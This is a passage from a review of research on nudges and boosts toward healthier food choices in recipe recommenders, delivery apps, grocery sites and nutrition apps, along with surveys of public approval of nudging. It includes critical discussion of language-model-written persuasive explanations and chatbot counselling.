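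The two versions recommended different recipes, so some or all of the improvement may come from the designers' rules. The system that asked questions favoured food with less fat and fewer calories for anyone with a body mass index above 24, whether or not that person wanted to lose weight. El Majjodi and colleagues suggest that the questions may encourage deliberation, which could also lead people to choose better. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking everyone the questions but using the answers to recommend recipes for only half of them.

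The published table of rules for weight goals assigns more calories to people who want to lose weight and fewer to people who want to gain it, which is probably an error in the table. If the system did work that way, it would have worked against users' stated goals, and the FSA score would not have reflected this because it doesn't include calories.

*Boosting Health?* had compared similar approaches and found a different result. Some users rated ten recipes, and others filled in a form about calories, cooking time, servings and the number of ingredients. The form did not improve health scores (8.39 against 8.23 for ratings, a difference that could be due to chance). People who used the form found choosing harder and were less satisfied with their choice. Starke and colleagues point out that a cruder algorithm processed the form answers than the ratings, so the lower satisfaction may be due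 more to poorer recommendations than to dislike of the questions.

It is also unclear who benefits from being asked questions. In the 2023 experiment, people who felt knowledgeable about food found the questions less effort, while those who felt less knowledgeable found it easier to pick a recipe they liked. In the British study, health-conscious people found the form more effort, although the scale for health consciousness was unreliable. A system that relies on questions may suit confident users, such as people already following a diet, but burden those who most need help.

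An app can also show several lists, each for a different purpose, rather than settle on one goal. Starke, Asotic and Trattner proposed this for recipes in *Serving Each User* (2021). According to El Majjodi and colleagues, users have rated interfaces with several lists more favourably than those with one. Marta could then find "less saturated fat" and "more like your cheesecake" on the same page. She could see how the app was trying to influence her and choose the list that fit her aim at that moment. The designers would still have to choose which list to put at the top.

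### Sentences that compare two recipes

A system can also give people reasons to choose a recipe. In *Tell Me Why*, Starke, Musto and colleagues (2023) offered 502 Americans three pairs of Italian recipes, one pair each of first courses, second courses and desserts. In each pair, one recipe came from an algorithm that took account of the person's health and needs, and the other was popular on an Italian recipe site. Participants could also reject both. Some saw no explanation, some saw a separate sentence about each recipe, and some saw a sentence that compared the two.

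Without text, people chose the healthier recipe 38.1 per cent of the time. Separate sentences raised this to 43.0 per cent, which could be chance, and comparisons raised it to 51.1 per cent. Comparisons probably worked better because a figure means little on its own. A reader may not know whether 12 g of fibre in a soup is a lot, but can easily see that it is more than 1 g.

The researchers wrote eight kinds of comparison. For five of them, the next table shows the share of choices that went to the healthier recipe, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

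| Subject of the comparison | Healthier recipe chosen | Clearly above no text? |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 38% | – |
| Health risks | 62% | Yes |
| Nutrients | 59% | Yes |
| Popularity | 53% | Yes |
| The user's weight goal | 49% | No |
| The user's wish for a healthy lifestyle | 39% | No |

The popularity sentence usually told people that the healthier recipe was less popular, yet more of them chose the healthier recipe. Either this result is due to chance, which the researchers acknowledge is possible given the many comparisons they made, or almost any text makes people reconsider. The two sentences that appealed to what users had said about themselves did less well than a plain comparison of nutrients.

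A user's goal and a health score can favor different recipes, as in the researchers' example of a popular seafood risotto and a chickpea soup, the healthier recommendation. For someone who wants to lose weight, the goal sentence supports the risotto because it has 308 kilocalories and the soup has 356. The lifestyle sentence supports the soup because of its FSA score. If the goal sentence persuaded the user to choose the risotto, that choice would count as a failure in an experiment that measures only how often people choose the healthier recipe.

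All the sentences contain information, but not all of them count as boosts. The example health-risk sentence gives the protein content of the risotto (22.7 g) and the soup (18.2 g), then warns that too much protein can cause constipation and dehydration. A difference of 4.5 g gives most people no reason to worry about either condition. The nutrient sentence is more plausibly a boost because it leaves the judgement to the reader, and it worked almost as well.

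In a second study, 504 people chose from each pair without text, then chose again from the same pair with a comparison. More of them picked the healthier first course the second time. There was no overall change for second courses and desserts, though sentences about health benefits or the recipe's difficulty made people less likely to choose the healthier dessert. People choosing a dessert may not want to be reminded of health benefits. People who see the same question again with an argument attached can also easily guess what the researchers hope for, so they have a reason to change their answer. The lack of overall change for second courses and desserts is therefore more informative than the change for first courses.

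Starke and colleagues recorded people's reasons for their choices but not how satisfied they were. Before the text appeared, people who chose the popular first course or dessert tended to cite taste, but afterwards this link was no longer clear. The text may have led people to care more about health, or only to give health as their reason.

### Conversation and language models

*Designing Persuasive Food Conversational Recommender Systems With Nudging and Socially-Aware Conversational Strategies* (Pecune, Callebert and Marsella, 2022) reports two experiments on persuasion with Cora, a chat system that asks users about their eating habits and what they feel like eating, then recommends a recipe. In the first experiment, some users had a friendly conversation with Cora and others had a strictly practical one. Users who had the friendly conversation had a better opinion of both the conversation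 and the system.

The second experiment used a decoy, a worse option shown beside the one being promoted to make it look better. In an earlier study that Pecune and colleagues describe, placing a small, unappealing apple next to a big, shiny one made people more likely to prefer apples to less healthy food. Cora could present a healthy recipe with a decoy and explain how the two differed. People found the comparison more useful than a single recommendation, and explanations in general improved their view of the system. But explaining the difference between the healthy recipe and its decoy made them less likely to want to use Cora.

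People may have realized they were being nudged and resented it. The explanation may also have been tedious or drawn attention to the healthy recipe's drawbacks. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it does not show whether anybody would have eaten better. It does give reason to doubt that disclosure will make every nudge acceptable, since a nudge may still work when disclosed but leave users less willing to return.

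Language models make tailored arguments easy to produce. In *Nudging Healthy Choices* (2025), El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues gave 240 people six personalised recipes, three healthy and three unhealthy. The recipes came with traffic-light labels, a short explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, six hashtags from the same model, or nothing added. They report that the additions led to significantly healthier choices.

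The model's prompt contained the recipe's FSA score, calories, fat and protein, along with the user's weight category, eating goal, sleep, exercise and level of depression. It instructed the model to convince the user to "prepare" the recipe if it was healthy and to "avoid preparing" it if it was not. The recipe's health category therefore determined which side the model argued for, and the user's personal details, including the eating goal, served as material for the argument.

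In one example from the study, the model describes a 142-kilocalorie dish of collard greens as ideal both for people with a high body mass index and for people with "a goal to gain weight". The second claim is poor advice, but it is what one would expect from a model instructed to recommend the dish to everybody, and users would have no way of knowing about that instruction. The instruction matters more with better models, because they write more plausible explanations than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

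El Majjodi and colleagues say the field has moved from improving predictions to studying the whole interface. They note that most food nudges still come from traditional statistical methods and that there has been little research on using language models to write explanations for food.

### Whose aims the systems served

The methods differ in what they promoted and in how much of the influence a user could see.

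| Method | What it promoted | What the user could see | Nudge or boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaner substitutes with better photos | Less fat | The recipes, but not how the system picked them | Nudge |
| Changed photos | A better FSA score | The photos, but not the editing | Nudge |
| Healthiest first | A better FSA score | The order, but not the rule | Nudge |
| Traffic lights alone | Guideline colours that users could apply to their own goals | The label | Some of each |
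| Traffic lights with an explanation | The same, with advice to avoid reds | The label and the advice | Mostly a boost |
| Questions at the start | Stated goals, mixed with the designers' health rules | The questions, but not the rules | Neither, since it changes which recipes appear |
| Several lists | Whichever goal the user picks | The lists | A nudge, if the order of the lists favours one goal |
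| Written comparisons | Usually the healthier recipe | The argument | A boost if balanced, otherwise a nudge |
| Decoy in a chat | The healthy recipe | The comparison | Nudge |
| Language-model explanations | The healthy recipe | The text, but not the instruction | Nudge |

Several of these systems asked people about their goals, and more than half of the participants in each *Tell Me Why* study wanted to lose weight. But the main measure of success was almost always the FSA score or how often people chose the recipe the researchers had classed as healthy. *Tell Me Why* came closest to testing users' own goals, by asking whether people had chosen a recipe because it fitted their food goals. In the first study, people who gave this reason were no more likely overall to have picked the healthier recipe than the popular one, though they were more likely to have done so for second courses. The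 second study found no link for any course. Many people evidently thought the popular recipe suited their goals just as well, and it sometimes did for someone counting calories.

A better measure would be easy to build. If Marta asks for less saturated fat, an experiment can record how much saturated fat is in the recipe she picks and ask her later what she thinks of the choice.

### One sitting and no meal

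In all these experiments, people made their choices on a screen, usually within a few minutes, and the researchers did not track what they later cooked or ate. Someone could choose the leaner curry without having to eat it, and still have fried chips that evening. The experiments on advance choice suggest that this biases the results toward healthier choices, since a recipe that someone might cook one day is even further off than a snack ordered for next week. The nudges may move choices less when people are hungry and the food is real, or they may move them more, since tired people may rely more heavily on photographs and on whatever comes first.

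A single session also cannot show how people respond to a nudge once the novelty wears off. Someone who notices after a month that the top recipe is always a salad may learn to scroll past it. These experiments also do not test the claim that boosts outlast nudges, or measure what people eat during the rest of the day. El Majjodi and colleagues point out that a person can choose a healthy dinner and still eat too much between meals.

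The participants were mostly students or paid members of online survey panels. Those in the *Tell Me Why* studies earned half a dollar each, and the 2023 experiment on labels and questions excluded 54 of its 360 participants, many for careless answers. People hurrying through a paid task may rely more on photographs and list order, and read explanations less, than someone planning a family dinner. Most of the recipes came from Allrecipes, and the same few researchers in Bergen and their collaborators ran most of the studies, so the agreement among the results is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

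## Trials on food-ordering platforms and in longer use

People usually eat what they order from a delivery platform or supermarket site, so these services are better places to test nudges than recipe sites. But most trials have used imitation sites where nobody pays for food or eats it. A few have run on live services, and a few others have followed people using a nutrition app for weeks or months.

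### Reordering restaurants and dishes

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that designs and tests nudges, built an imitation delivery site called Take a BITe, with 21 invented restaurants and 570 dishes and drinks, each in three sizes. Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, asked 9,003 British users of delivery apps to order a meal for themselves on the site. The control group saw restaurants and dishes in random order and put an average of 1,382 kilocalories in their baskets. Four other groups saw them in a deliberate order.

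| What came first | Change in kilocalories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes with the fewest calories | −88 | −130 to −45 |
| Restaurants with the leanest main courses | −161 | −201 to −121 |
| Both | −209 | −248 to −168 |
| Both, ranked by calories divided by price | −117 | −158 to −74 |

Repositioning restaurants had almost twice the effect of repositioning dishes, probably because the choice of restaurant determines what kind of food a person will eat. Someone who opens the app for a burger and orders sushi has departed further from her plan than someone who picks a leaner burger. The larger reduction in calories may therefore leave users further from what they wanted. Bianchi and colleagues measured calories and spending, which cannot show whether this happened.

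The two calorie-only rankings that moved restaurants also worked better on phones than on computers. A phone shows fewer restaurants at once, so people may have chosen from the first few without scrolling further. If so, part of the effect comes from people not seeing all their options, and a click on the top restaurant is weak evidence of how they would compare it with the others.

The last ranking, which divided calories by price, was meant to protect the platform's income. All three calorie-only rankings lowered the price of the average basket, which gives a company a reason to refuse them. The last ranking put low-calorie, expensive food at the top. This raised spending but lost 44 per cent of the calorie reduction, and it steered people towards more expensive meals they had not asked for. A user who wanted to eat less and spend less would have done better with the ranking that ignored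 price.

These figures also depend on the control group seeing restaurants in random order. Real platforms may already list popular or sponsored restaurants first, so listing healthier ones first could have a larger or smaller effect there.

### Calorie labels and larger portions

Calorie labels add information without changing the list. Luick, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Do calorie labels change energy purchased in a simulated online food delivery*, tested seven label designs on the same imitation site with 8,780 people. Without labels, the average order was 1,408 kilocalories.

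| Label | Change in kilocalories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Large, beside the price | −33 | −88 to 24 |
| Small, beside the price | −52 | −105 to 2 |
| Large, beside the dish's name | −60 | −111 to −6 |
| Small, beside the dish's name | −73 | −125 to −19 |
| Large, beside the price, with a total at checkout | −85 | −137 to −30 |
| Large, beside the price, with a switch to show labels | −109 | −159 to −57 |
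| Large, beside the price, with a switch to hide labels | −110 | −161 to −57 |

Taken together, the labels cut orders by 75 kilocalories (34 to 114). The two designs with the largest estimates let users decide whether to see calories, so a platform may be able to offer that choice without weakening the labels' effect. The switch that turned the labels on or off may also have worked as a reminder, since it mentioned calories on the list of restaurants, before users opened a menu.

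A response to a calorie label is better evidence of what someone wants than a response to reordering, because a person who reads two numbers and picks the lower one has at least considered calories, while people may pick the first restaurant without thinking. Choosing the lower number is still weak evidence of a reflective goal, because the page also told everyone that adults need around 2,000 kilocalories a day, and some people may have felt they ought to comply.

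The labels reduced orders by 110 kilocalories among people with a body mass index below 25. Among people with overweight or obesity, the estimated reduction was 42 kilocalories, with an interval from a reduction of 95 to an increase of 12. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that labels most help people with a medical reason to eat less. Some of the people who cut back may not have wanted to lose weight. A later section covers objections to calorie labels, including their possible effects on people with eating disorders.

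*The impact of calorie labelling and proportional pricing on out of home food orders* (Finlay, Boyland and colleagues, 2023) combined calorie labels with a change in prices. Restaurants usually charge only a little more for a much larger portion. Under proportional pricing, a drink with 50 per cent more calories costs 50 per cent more. This goes beyond a nudge because it can change prices a great deal. In the trial, 1,126 people placed imaginary orders at a coffee shop, a sandwich shop and a fast-food restaurant.

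Labels lowered coffee-shop orders by 19 kilocalories (5 to 33) and fast-food orders by 54 (22 to 86), with no clear effect on sandwich orders. Proportional pricing cut the odds of choosing a larger coffee-shop drink by 42 per cent but raised fast-food orders by 51 kilocalories (20 to 83). Perhaps the pricing led some people to skip the large meal and add a side dish instead. Finlay and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of eating disorders or on a restrictive diet, so the trial left out many of the people whose aims differ most from their usual orders.

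Portion size can also change without a change in price. The Hospitalist reports a trial with 6,000 people in which making smaller portions the default cut calories by 6 to 13 per cent.

Larger restaurant chains in England have had to display calories since April 2022, including on delivery apps. According to the British Nutrition Foundation, the rule has raised awareness but had small or mixed effects on what people buy. These effects are weaker than results from the imitation sites would suggest. The foundation sees more promise in restaurants changing their recipes and menus in response to the rule.

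### A chance of getting the meal

On Take a BITe, Marta could order a salad without having to pay for it or eat it, and then have cheesecake for dinner. If a trial required her to pay for the salad and eat it, she would have to consider whether she wanted it, which would give her a reason to order what she would order at home.

Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024) supplied some of that reason in *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps*. They gave 4,008 British adults a £20 budget on an imitation app with nine restaurants. Each person had a 1 in 30 chance of receiving the meal they ordered and the unspent money. The budget was therefore worth only 67p on average, which is a weak incentive, but people still stood to lose by ordering a meal they would not want to eat.

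The trial aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. One group saw a tax that raised the price of meat dishes by an average of 10 per cent, another saw traffic-light carbon labels, and a third saw the restaurants and dishes with the lowest emissions listed first. Only listing low-emission options first had a clear effect. It cut emissions per order by 0.3 kg, or about 12 per cent, and calories by 55, or 5 per cent. The meals also had slightly better nutritional scores.

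Bianchi and colleagues' largest reduction was 209 kilocalories, almost four times as great. Real stakes may explain some of the difference, but so may Lohmann and colleagues' decisions to sort by carbon, which matches calories only loosely, and to limit people to two items. To isolate the effect of stakes, a researcher would have to test the same menu with and without the chance of receiving a meal. Bianchi and colleagues note that earlier work found larger effects in online experiments than in real purchases, though usually in the same direction.

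People who saw the low-carbon options first were also slightly more satisfied with their choice than the control group. They gave their ratings before eating, and their satisfaction with the meal's effect on health or climate did not change. Only 11 per cent of all participants named climate as a reason for their choice, so most did not pick the low-carbon meals to meet a climate goal, even if they were content with them.

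The new order had a larger effect on men than on women, and on people who took part near a mealtime, when they were probably hungrier. It also had a larger effect on people who ordered in under a minute, which suggests that it worked partly because people weren't paying attention. People who reported good self-control over their eating responded more than those who reported little. Lohmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the new order made it easier for these people to act on intentions they already had. If that is right, the same nudge can help some users follow a plan and lead others to order something they hadn't thought about. A platform could tell these users apart by asking about their plans before they order.

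### Live restaurants and supermarkets

In a trial on the delivery service Deliveroo, customers paid for their food and ate it. The trial is part of SALIENT, a British research programme whose members include eight universities, the Behavioural Insights Team and the charity Nesta. At an event in March, Nesta (2026) and its partners presented findings from the programme's ten trials and, for the first time, lessons from the programme as a whole.

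In *Leveraging choice architecture to promote healthier online food choices*, Valencia-Torres, Panayotidis and colleagues changed the Deliveroo menu of the restaurant chain Maki & Ramen in three ways. They moved popular lower-calorie dishes to the top of each category, made a lower-calorie noodle the default in every ramen, and invited customers to swap the broth in some dishes and "save 650 calories". Deliveroo could not show different menus to individual customers, so groups of branches switched on different dates. This let the researchers compare branches that had switched with those that had not yet done so.

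Over 24 weeks in 2025, the new menu cut the average ramen dish by 47 kilocalories (5 per cent) and the average order by 82 (4.7 per cent), with no significant change in restaurants' revenue. SALIENT had worried that customers would add other food to make up for a lighter ramen. The dish and the order shrank by similar percentages, so there is no sign of this within the order, though customers may have eaten more later. In the nearest simulated comparison, by Bianchi and colleagues, reordering the dishes alone cut baskets by about 6 per cent. The live result is in the same range, but the new menu combined reordering with a default and a swap prompt. The poster gives no confidence intervals, so the estimate's precision is hard to judge.

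Part of the reduction also required no change in customers' preferences. SALIENT's *Healthy Choices in Online Delivery Apps* points out that the new default lowers calories because the same dish now comes with a leaner noodle. Customers who don't care about noodles lose nothing, but those who like the old noodle and don't notice they can change back get a worse meal. The broth prompt is easier to defend, because customers see what the swap would save and have to agree to it. The trial tested all three changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

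Supermarkets can offer swaps in the same way. Wu, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases*, tested a browser extension with 185 Australians with high blood pressure who bought groceries online. When a shopper selected a product, the extension suggested similar ones with less salt and an equal or better overall health rating. The shopper could ignore the suggestion. Shoppers with the extension also received emailed advice on blood pressure every two weeks, while the control group shopped as usual.

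Over 12 weeks, the group with the extension bought packaged food with 204 mg less sodium per 1,000 kilocalories (56 to 352), a reduction of about 16 per cent. The effect was as large in the last month as in the first. Shoppers accepted at least one swap in about a third of their sessions. They kept accepting swaps at the same rate throughout, so some may have gone back to the saltier product each time and needed the prompt again.

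The trial detected no change in blood pressure, in the sodium in participants' urine or in the overall quality of their diet. It was too small to rule out a useful effect on blood pressure. Wu and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,966 people and changed the main outcome from blood pressure to purchases when they could not recruit that many. They estimate that the lower sodium would reduce blood pressure by about 1 mmHg. But *A Behaviorally Informed Mobile App to Improve the Nutritional Quality of Grocery Shopping* describes three earlier trials of salt-swap apps in which people also bought less salt without evidence that they consumed less. They may have added salt at the table or eaten salty food elsewhere.

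It was also hard to get people to use the extension. Of 550 people who began a five-week trial run, 365 dropped out or failed to qualify, including 135 who never installed it. Those who remained were probably unusually committed. Even so, only 41 per cent of them had ever been advised to cut down on salt, and the researchers did not tell them in advance that the study was about salt. They were willing to accept swaps, which suggests that many welcomed the help, but nobody had asked whether they wanted less salt. Marta did ask for less saturated fat, and the same kind of system could act on that request directly. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier trial in an online grocery store in which swaps led people to buy less saturated fat.

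Labels may account for much of the effect of such systems. In *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint of grocery purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 1,201 Americans shop three times, a week apart, in an imitation store with 5,550 products. The researchers told participants that 25 of them would receive the groceries they picked, but later gave the winners money instead. For one group, the store showed a health grade beside each product and offered a healthier alternative whenever someone selected a product graded C or below.

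Compared with the control group, the health grades and swaps together raised the average health score of people's groceries by 4.7 points on a scale from 1 to 100 (3.3 to 6.0). Shoppers given both saw only 2.3 swap offers per trip and accepted 27 per cent of them, or about 0.6 swaps in a basket of 11 items. Each swap would have had to raise an item's score by about 85 points to account for the whole improvement, so most of it probably came from people reading the grades and choosing differently in the first place. The grades and swaps also slightly increased feelings such as guilt and worry.

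Evidence from physical stores is less precise. The British supermarket chain Asda (2026) says that most of its trials with Nesta increased sales of healthier products by at least 10 per cent. According to The Grocer, there were eight trials in up to 20 stores, none large enough to reach the partners' target of removing about 30 kilocalories a day from customers' diets. Higher sales of healthier products also do not show that customers cut calories, because they may have added these products to their usual shopping without buying less of anything else.

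### Weeks and months of use

A nutrition assistant takes more effort to use than a supermarket swap because people usually have to record what they eat, but it can also learn more about them. *Effects and challenges of using a nutrition assistance system* (Hauptmann et al., 2022) followed 34 people who used the Nutrilize app for two to three months. The app compared their recorded food with recommended amounts of each nutrient, showed the gaps and suggested recipes.

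Participants' nutrient intake moved closer to the recommended amounts the longer they took part. In a two-week study of the same app with 98 people, time in the study made no significant difference, so short trials may miss gradual changes. The nutrient display contributed more than the recipe suggestions. In interviews, users complained that the recipes lacked variety and doubted that the suggestions were healthy or suited them. The display's larger contribution gives some support to Elsweiler and colleagues' case for boosts, since feedback lets people decide for themselves what to eat. But the longer study had only 34 volunteers, and recording food can change what people eat even without an app's advice.

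A workplace restaurant is a simpler setting, with a known menu and regular customers. In *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (2025), De Croon, Segovia-Lizano and colleagues tested a meal recommender for seven weeks at a pharmaceutical company. Employees filled in a questionnaire about their diet, and the system worked out which nutrients they were short of. It then ranked the day's meals, giving fixed weights of 65 per cent to nutritional needs, 25 per cent to similarity to past choices and 10 per cent to popularity. A "why" button explained the recommendation and showed these weights.

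Of 176 employees who signed up, 136 completed the questionnaire and placed at least two orders, and 41 finished the study. The 136 placed 1,031 orders, about one a week each, though some were imaginary because the pandemic kept people at home. Among those who finished, 33 thought the explanations adequately justified the recommendations, but only 22 said the recommendations matched their tastes. Some complained of getting nearly the same advice every day. When a kitchen offers 10 to 20 meals a day, the system has few left to recommend after removing those a person cannot or will not eat.

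The diet results are mildly encouraging but too weak to establish an effect. For example, six of the 41 participants relied on potatoes, rice and pasta for carbohydrate before the study, and three did afterwards. No comparison group used the restaurant without the app, and the people who stayed for seven weeks were probably the keenest. De Croon and colleagues acknowledge that participants were more interested in healthy eating than most people.

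People could see from the explanations how much weight nutrition was given, but they could not change it. The researchers had set it at 65 per cent after consulting users, dietitians and other interested parties. An employee who wanted a lunch she would enjoy and a healthier dinner at home could block ingredients and rate meals, but she could not lower the weight to, say, 30 per cent.

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models improve a nutrition chatbot. All 81 people who completed the seven-week trial kept a food diary, which the chatbot summarised for them. One group received fixed messages, and a second received those messages reworded by a language model. A third received the reworded messages and could also get counselling from a model trained on expert-reviewed supportive replies to dietary problems.

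In a separate test before the trial, people preferred about 65 per cent of the reworded messages to the originals, but the rewording brought no clear benefit in daily use. The researchers measured how close participants came to their diary app's targets for calories and five nutrients. Only one of 18 comparisons between groups was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Emotional well-being did not clearly differ between groups either.

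Participants received weekly vouchers, which probably explains why 81 of the 87 who started finished. Their interest still faded, and between the first and last weeks the number of messages they sent fell by 58 per cent in the group with fixed messages and 52 per cent in the group with counselling. People with counselling used the chatbot on more days than those with fixed messages, so a company that judged counselling by engagement would have counted it a success, even though they did not eat measurably closer to their targets.

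The trial is weak evidence of what current assistants could do. It used Llama 3 8B, a small model even in 2024, and the counselling feature had no access to the food diary, so a user who asked about snacking got general comfort. One participant objected to a message that snacking can "fuel your body", which sounded like approval of a habit the person might have wanted to break. A stronger model that could read the diary and ask about the user's aims might give better advice, but it would need its own trial, because users could prefer its messages without eating differently.

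### The dispute over average effects

Reviews that combine many trials disagree about how well nudges work. They usually express results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Cadario and Chandon (2020), in *Which Healthy Eating Nudges Work Best?*, combined 299 effects from field experiments on food. The average *d* was 0.23, which they equate to 124 fewer kilocalories a day. The size depended on the method:

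| Type of nudge | Average *d* | Kilocalories a day |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels and better visibility | 0.12 | −64 |
| Appeals to feeling, such as attractive descriptions | 0.24 | −129 |
| Changes to convenience or portion size | 0.39 | −209 |

The pattern was similar on the imitation delivery sites, where changing the order of restaurants had larger effects than adding labels. Cadario and Chandon also found smaller effects in grocery stores than in restaurants and cafeterias.

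Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 440 effects from many areas, including finance and energy use. Their corrected average was 0.43, and food choices responded most strongly. But journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. If ten teams test a nudge that doesn't work, and only the two that get positive results by chance publish, anyone reviewing the published studies will conclude that it works.

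Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They fitted statistical models with different assumptions about whether nudges work, how much their effects vary and how strongly journals favour positive results. They averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. Mertens and colleagues had calculated that it could be as low as 0.08 if publication bias was severe, so much of the dispute is about how severe it was.

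To correct for missing studies, researchers have to infer them from patterns in the published ones, such as a surplus of results just past the threshold of significance, or small studies with large effects. The second pattern may also arise because researchers test their strongest nudges in small, closely supervised studies. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a great deal, so some nudges could work well even though the corrected average is near zero. But a designer should not expect an untested nudge to work just because the published average is high.

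Bianchi and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because they registered their analysis in advance and tested thousands of people. Chance in a small sample therefore cannot explain the reduction of 209 kilocalories. It is still unclear whether people would order the same food if they had to pay for it and eat it, and correcting for publication bias cannot resolve that.

Reviews of ordering platforms have little data on real purchases. *A Systematic Review of Food Swap Interventions used in Grocery Store Settings*, which searched for studies up to January 2025, found 11 trials. Seven used imitation online supermarkets, three used real ones and one took place in a physical store. The review describes the results in words and does not calculate an average effect.

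Even a reliable effect on each order may change a diet very little. The Deliveroo menu cut orders by 82 kilocalories. For someone who orders once a week, eats the whole order alone and doesn't eat more later to compensate, that is under 12 kilocalories a day, less than half of the 30 that Asda and Nesta were aiming for.

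## Surveys and price measures of whether people welcome health nudges

Most of these trials recorded what people ordered, and a few asked how satisfied they were with it. Neither shows whether people wanted a menu to influence them. Other researchers have asked people which nudges they approve of and how much they would pay to have or avoid one.

### Approval in six European countries

*Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) reports a September 2015 survey on 15 hypothetical policies. It used representative online samples of about 1,000 people per country, and 2,000 in the UK. Respondents could only approve or disapprove. The table gives the percentage who approved of each of the nine policies that concerned food.

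| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to help parents choose healthier food | 89 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 |
| Warnings on very salty products | 83 | 88 | 90 | 73 | 69 | 69 |
| Traffic-light labels | 77 | 86 | 74 | 79 | 62 | 52 |
| Healthiest food in prominent places in shops | 78 | 74 | 85 | 63 | 59 | 48 |
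| No sweets at supermarket checkouts | 54 | 82 | 75 | 69 | 44 | 57 |
| One meat-free day a week in public canteens | 72 | 52 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 30 |
| Cinema messages against smoking and overeating | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 |
| Subliminal cinema adverts against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 |

The two cinema policies have the same aim, but viewers would not consciously notice the subliminal adverts. Approval of the subliminal version was lower by 18 to 26 points in Italy, the UK, France and Germany, 10 points in Denmark and 3 points in Hungary. Many people evidently accept the aim but reject an influence they cannot see. A recipe site that secretly dims its burger photographs is more like a subliminal advert than a calorie label.

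Approval also varies by country. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, in *Behavioral Insights All Over the World?*, sort countries into three groups. In the first, large majorities approve of nearly all nudges. In the second, majorities approve if a nudge fits most people's interests and has no illicit purpose. In the third, approval is markedly lower. *Trusting nudges*, a survey of five countries, finds that approval correlates with trust.

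Respondents give up nothing by approving of a nudge. The questions mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives, and most of the policies placed the burden on businesses. Someone who never buys sweets at the checkout loses nothing if shops remove them. Reisch and Sunstein accept that people may support a nudge because it "sounds good" and might change their minds on reflection.

These policies also concern shops, restaurants and cinemas, whereas a recommender can reorder dishes for one person without anyone else seeing the result. A newer German survey of 451 people is a little closer to that case because it asked about defaults in food choice. According to Nutrition Insight's *Smart food choice nudges promote public health*, the researchers concluded that the most promising ways to raise support were to make the nudge more transparent and easier to avoid. An app could do both by labelling its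 "healthiest first" order and offering a button to change it.

### Accepting the aim but disliking the method

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, tried to separate objections to a policy's aim from objections to its method. They ran online experiments with students in Germany, Israel and the United States. In one scenario, employees could have 8 per cent of their salary paid automatically into a savings account and could cancel at any time. Some students imagined choosing whether to join, while others imagined that the government had required employers to enrol them.

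| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join by their own choice | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in if enrolled by government order | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Among those who would join, disliked the government order | 59% | 26% | 42% |

Germans and Americans who gave their opinion of the policy first were less likely to say they would stay enrolled, and they account for the lower figure in each range. In Israel the order made almost no difference. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the drop reflects psychological reactance, or resistance to perceived pressure, even towards something a person would otherwise have chosen. In a real workplace, inertia would probably keep many of these people enrolled, though they might resent it, so a high enrolment rate would not show that they welcomed the nudge. However, the students' choices were hypothetical, and an earlier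 experiment found no change in behaviour when people were told about a default.

In the first of two other scenarios, both about food, the government could make restaurants list dishes from most to least healthy, or provide a phone app with nutrition information. Between 14 and 25 per cent of students wanted no government action. Of the rest, 21 per cent in the United States, 35 per cent in Israel and 37 per cent in Germany preferred the app even if it improved fewer people's diets. Almost half of those who preferred the app would give up at least 12 per cent in effectiveness to get it. At least half of the students in each country chose whichever policy worked better.

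In the second, workplace cafeterias would play background music that unconsciously led people to avoid unhealthy food. No more than 4 per cent of students in any country disagreed with the aim of eating less unhealthy food, and no more than 6 per cent disliked green labels on healthy dishes, but 31 to 45 per cent disliked the music. Worry about manipulation best predicted this dislike in Germany and Israel. In the United States, students who disliked the music tended to worry about personal responsibility and where such policies might lead. Even among students who did not object to the music, roughly half had concerns about manipulation.

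Fewer people disliked the music when the employer chose it instead of the government. The share fell from 45 to 18 per cent in Israel and from 31 to 14 per cent in the United States, with a smaller and less certain drop in Germany. A delivery company might therefore meet less resistance than a ministry, but customers may suspect it of promoting whatever earns it the most, whereas an employer has some reason to want healthy staff.

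### The price of knowing the calories

Approval rates count mild and strong dislike equally. Economists measure the strength of a preference by willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to have something, which is negative if they would pay to avoid it. In *How much is a calorie worth?*, Rafiq (2019) asked people what they would pay to have or avoid a law requiring calories on menus. More people favoured the law than opposed it.

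*They Ruined Popcorn* (Sunstein, 2018) takes its title from one person's reaction to calorie labels. Governments often estimate the value of a label from the illness it should prevent. Sunstein argues that this overstates the gain to consumers, because many people lose something when they read a label, whether or not they choose differently. Nestle (2014) found that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration tried to count part of this loss in its analysis of menu labels by including the enjoyment people lose when they give up food they like. Sunstein considers willingness to pay the best measure in principle, but people may not know enough about a label's effects to put a sensible price on it, and their tastes may change after they have seen it.

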